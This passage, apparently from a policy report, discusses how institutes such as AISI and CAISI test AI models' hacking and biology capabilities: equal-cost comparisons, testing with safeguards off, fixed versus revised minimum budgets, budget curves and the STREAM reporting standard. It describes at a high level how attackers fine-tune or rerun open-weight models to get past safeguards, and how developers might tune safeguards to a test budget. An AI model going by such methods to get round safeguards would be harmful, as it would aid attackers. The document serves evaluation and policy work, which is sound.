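For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. An equal-money test might narrow the gap between them, or close it on some tasks. It might also change nothing, because repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the frontier. AISI can't yet tell whether models stall there because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track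 of what they're doing on long tasks. The prices are also approximate, since AISI ran the open models through other suppliers.

Refusals are easier to equalise. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested American closed models with their safeguards switched off. The safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hadn't stopped it attempting attacks. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

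A common budget can't make results comparable if testers can't run the same tests on every model. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of the way it was hosted. Its overall cyber rating rests on one benchmark, so it is less certain than the ratings of the other models.

CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2 separately and judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model released about six months earlier. That gap falls within AISI's range of four to seven months, although CAISI measured general ability and AISI measured only hacking. The agreement is mildly reassuring about such comparisons. Neither institute has published a similar comparison for models fine-tuned to do harm.

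### The case against a single figure

As prices fall, a test result goes out of date faster than the dollar budget behind it, although the most common worry is about the budget. A group with $1 million today will probably have about $1 million in two years, so the figure can still describe the same attacker, but the money will buy more. If the cost of fine-tuning halved every year (an invented rate), a $1 million attacker in 2029 could do four times as much training as in 2027. A developer that published weights in 2027 and wanted to cover that later attacker would have to spend $4 million on its 2027 test, because it can't withdraw the weights when prices drop. AISI makes a similar point about tokens, noting that capabilities too expensive for most people today may become affordable without any change to the model.

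Falling prices also spoil comparisons between years. In 2029, $1 million would buy four times as much fine-tuning as in 2027, so part of any rise in the score would come from cheaper computing. Stating the budget in GPU-hours would remove the effect of prices, but not of faster chips or better training methods.

A single figure also can't suit every attacker. One million dollars is a thousand times what Zhang's radicalised microbiologist has, and less than Anthropic's example of a well-resourced weapons programme could spend. A single figure doesn't settle how to divide the money either. Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, while AISI has found that more test-time compute substantially improves many models. An attacker who spent the whole $1 million on running a model could afford nearly 12,000 of the $85 runs in AISI's comparison. If the rule didn't specify a split, a developer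 could comply while putting most of the money into whichever activity raised the score least.

Developers could also build safeguards to withstand exactly the official budget, which would weaken the safeguards and make results less comparable. Two models might both pass at $1 million and have the same published results, even if one would fail at $1.1 million and the other only at $100 million. *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws a similar lesson from Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars.

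Perhaps the most serious objection is that a fixed budget would become a ceiling. OpenAI's seven-figure attacker could have had almost $10 million, and under a $1 million rule the company could test with a tenth of that and cite the rule. Even testers with no product to sell find it hard to move on from an established figure. AISI used its 2.5-million cap for the July 2026 comparison, although its own research had shown that larger budgets uncover more, and it used the 70-task version of its suite so that it could compare the results with older ones. METR's review also quotes AISI as saying that it uses the cap because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI dealt with this by running the larger budget too, which a company close to a launch date might not do.

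#### A minimum that moves

Some of these objections are much weaker if the figure is a minimum and somebody revises it on a schedule. The EU Code already treats its figure for attackers trying to steal model weights this way. A developer whose risk scenario involved a richer group would still have to match that group's budget. A yearly revision could recalculate how many GPU-hours the money buys and add any new method that had become cheap. Biology and hacking could also have separate minimums, since the same sum buys such different things in each.

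Each revision of the minimum budget would make new results hard to compare with old ones. Developers could link the two sets by testing one reference model at both the old and the new minimum, to show how much of a change in scores came from the budget. Statisticians do something similar when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. An open-weight model would be the best reference because anyone could repeat the test. One obvious candidate is gpt-oss, since OpenAI has already published its scores before and after fine-tuning.

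A minimum budget does less to answer the other two objections. Developers in a hurry will still tend to stop at the minimum unless they have to explain why it was enough for their model. They could also still design safeguards to withstand only slightly more than the minimum, and revising it once a year wouldn't help with weights people had already downloaded.

### Results at several budgets

Testing at a single budget can also rank two models in the wrong order for some attackers. In this invented example, two developers run the same test after three different amounts of fine-tuning.

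| Spending on fine-tuning (invented) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50% | 40% |
| $100,000 | 54% | 50% |
| $1 million | 58% | 60% |

An official budget of $100,000 would make X look more dangerous, and one of $1 million would make Y look more dangerous. If the scores rise steadily between the rows, they are equal at about $460,000. Y reaches a 60% threshold at $1 million, and X would reach it at about $3.2 million. A comparison at either budget would be fair but would leave out what some readers most needed to know.

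Running all three tests would use $1.11 million of computing, only 11% more than the largest test alone.

AISI wants evaluators to report results as a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score, especially where performance may still be rising when the test stops. It warns that scores from restricted budgets can make comparisons between models unequal. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether there is a point where more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A public minimum could then be based on measurement. But that point will differ from model to model, so the minimum would work better as a rule for finding the budget than as a fixed number. All this work concerns test-time compute, and a comparable programme for fine-tuning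 would be much more expensive.

In a poster, Caparelli Piochi proposes writing something like a fixed budget into the EU Code of Practice through technical annexes. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for each call to a model, support the declaration with signed specifications and logs, and run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget. The proposal needs no scientific breakthrough, but the declared budget reflects customers' use of a model better than attackers' use. As Caparelli Piochi notes, an agent may call a model hundreds of times in a single task, so a limit on each call doesn't limit an attacker's total budget. Someone who has downloaded the weights can set any limit they like. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi asks only that developers disclose the budget in the model card, the document published with a model.

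Publishing a curve that shows where more spending raises the score helps attackers decide how much to spend. This may matter little for hacking, since attackers can measure the curve themselves. For biology, a developer might reasonably give the full curve to a testing institute and publish only whether the score was still rising at the largest budget.

### Disclosing the effort

Firms can state the budget they used even if they never agree on a common one. The most detailed guide to doing so is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in 2025 in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under its 28 criteria, a report earns full credit for elicitation only if it describes in detail how the testers prompted the model, what tools it had, what data they fine-tuned it on, and what limits they set on time or tokens. Its sample text also includes labour, with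 six researchers working for eight weeks and outside specialists contributing 120 hours. If some details are too sensitive to print, an independent body can inspect them and vouch for the testing in the report.

Another criterion covers results under different conditions. In the sample table, an imaginary model scores 47.3% in the standard test, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets longer limits and five attempts. That is close to the curve AISI wants. However, a developer can get full credit without running any such tests if it explains why. The criteria also cover the fine-tuning data but not, explicitly, the compute used for fine-tuning, which a developer could report in one line as GPU-hours.

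Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped to write the standard, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three predate the standard, and none gave full details of elicitation. Each included a version of the same SecureBio test of practical virology, yet readers would struggle to compare the results. Only Google gave confidence intervals for the test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. OpenAI and Google had also used an early version with slightly different questions.

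Question format also affected the results. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on questions with one correct option. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, which requires finding every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the models. If both firms had used that format, equal fine-tuning budgets would not have revealed the difference.

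According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members of NAAIMES agree that evaluators should report each test separately and describe the elicitation behind it, but they haven't agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be. A stricter template makes it easier to compare one firm's budget with another's, but it may not fit tests as different as a virology quiz and a simulated network attack.

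*STREAM (ChemBio)* grades how well a report describes a test and leaves readers to judge the test itself. A developer could therefore earn full marks for a thorough report on a $10,000 test. Readers who also had a rival's report on a $1 million test would know not to compare the two models' scores, but they couldn't work out what the first model would have scored with $1 million of fine-tuning.
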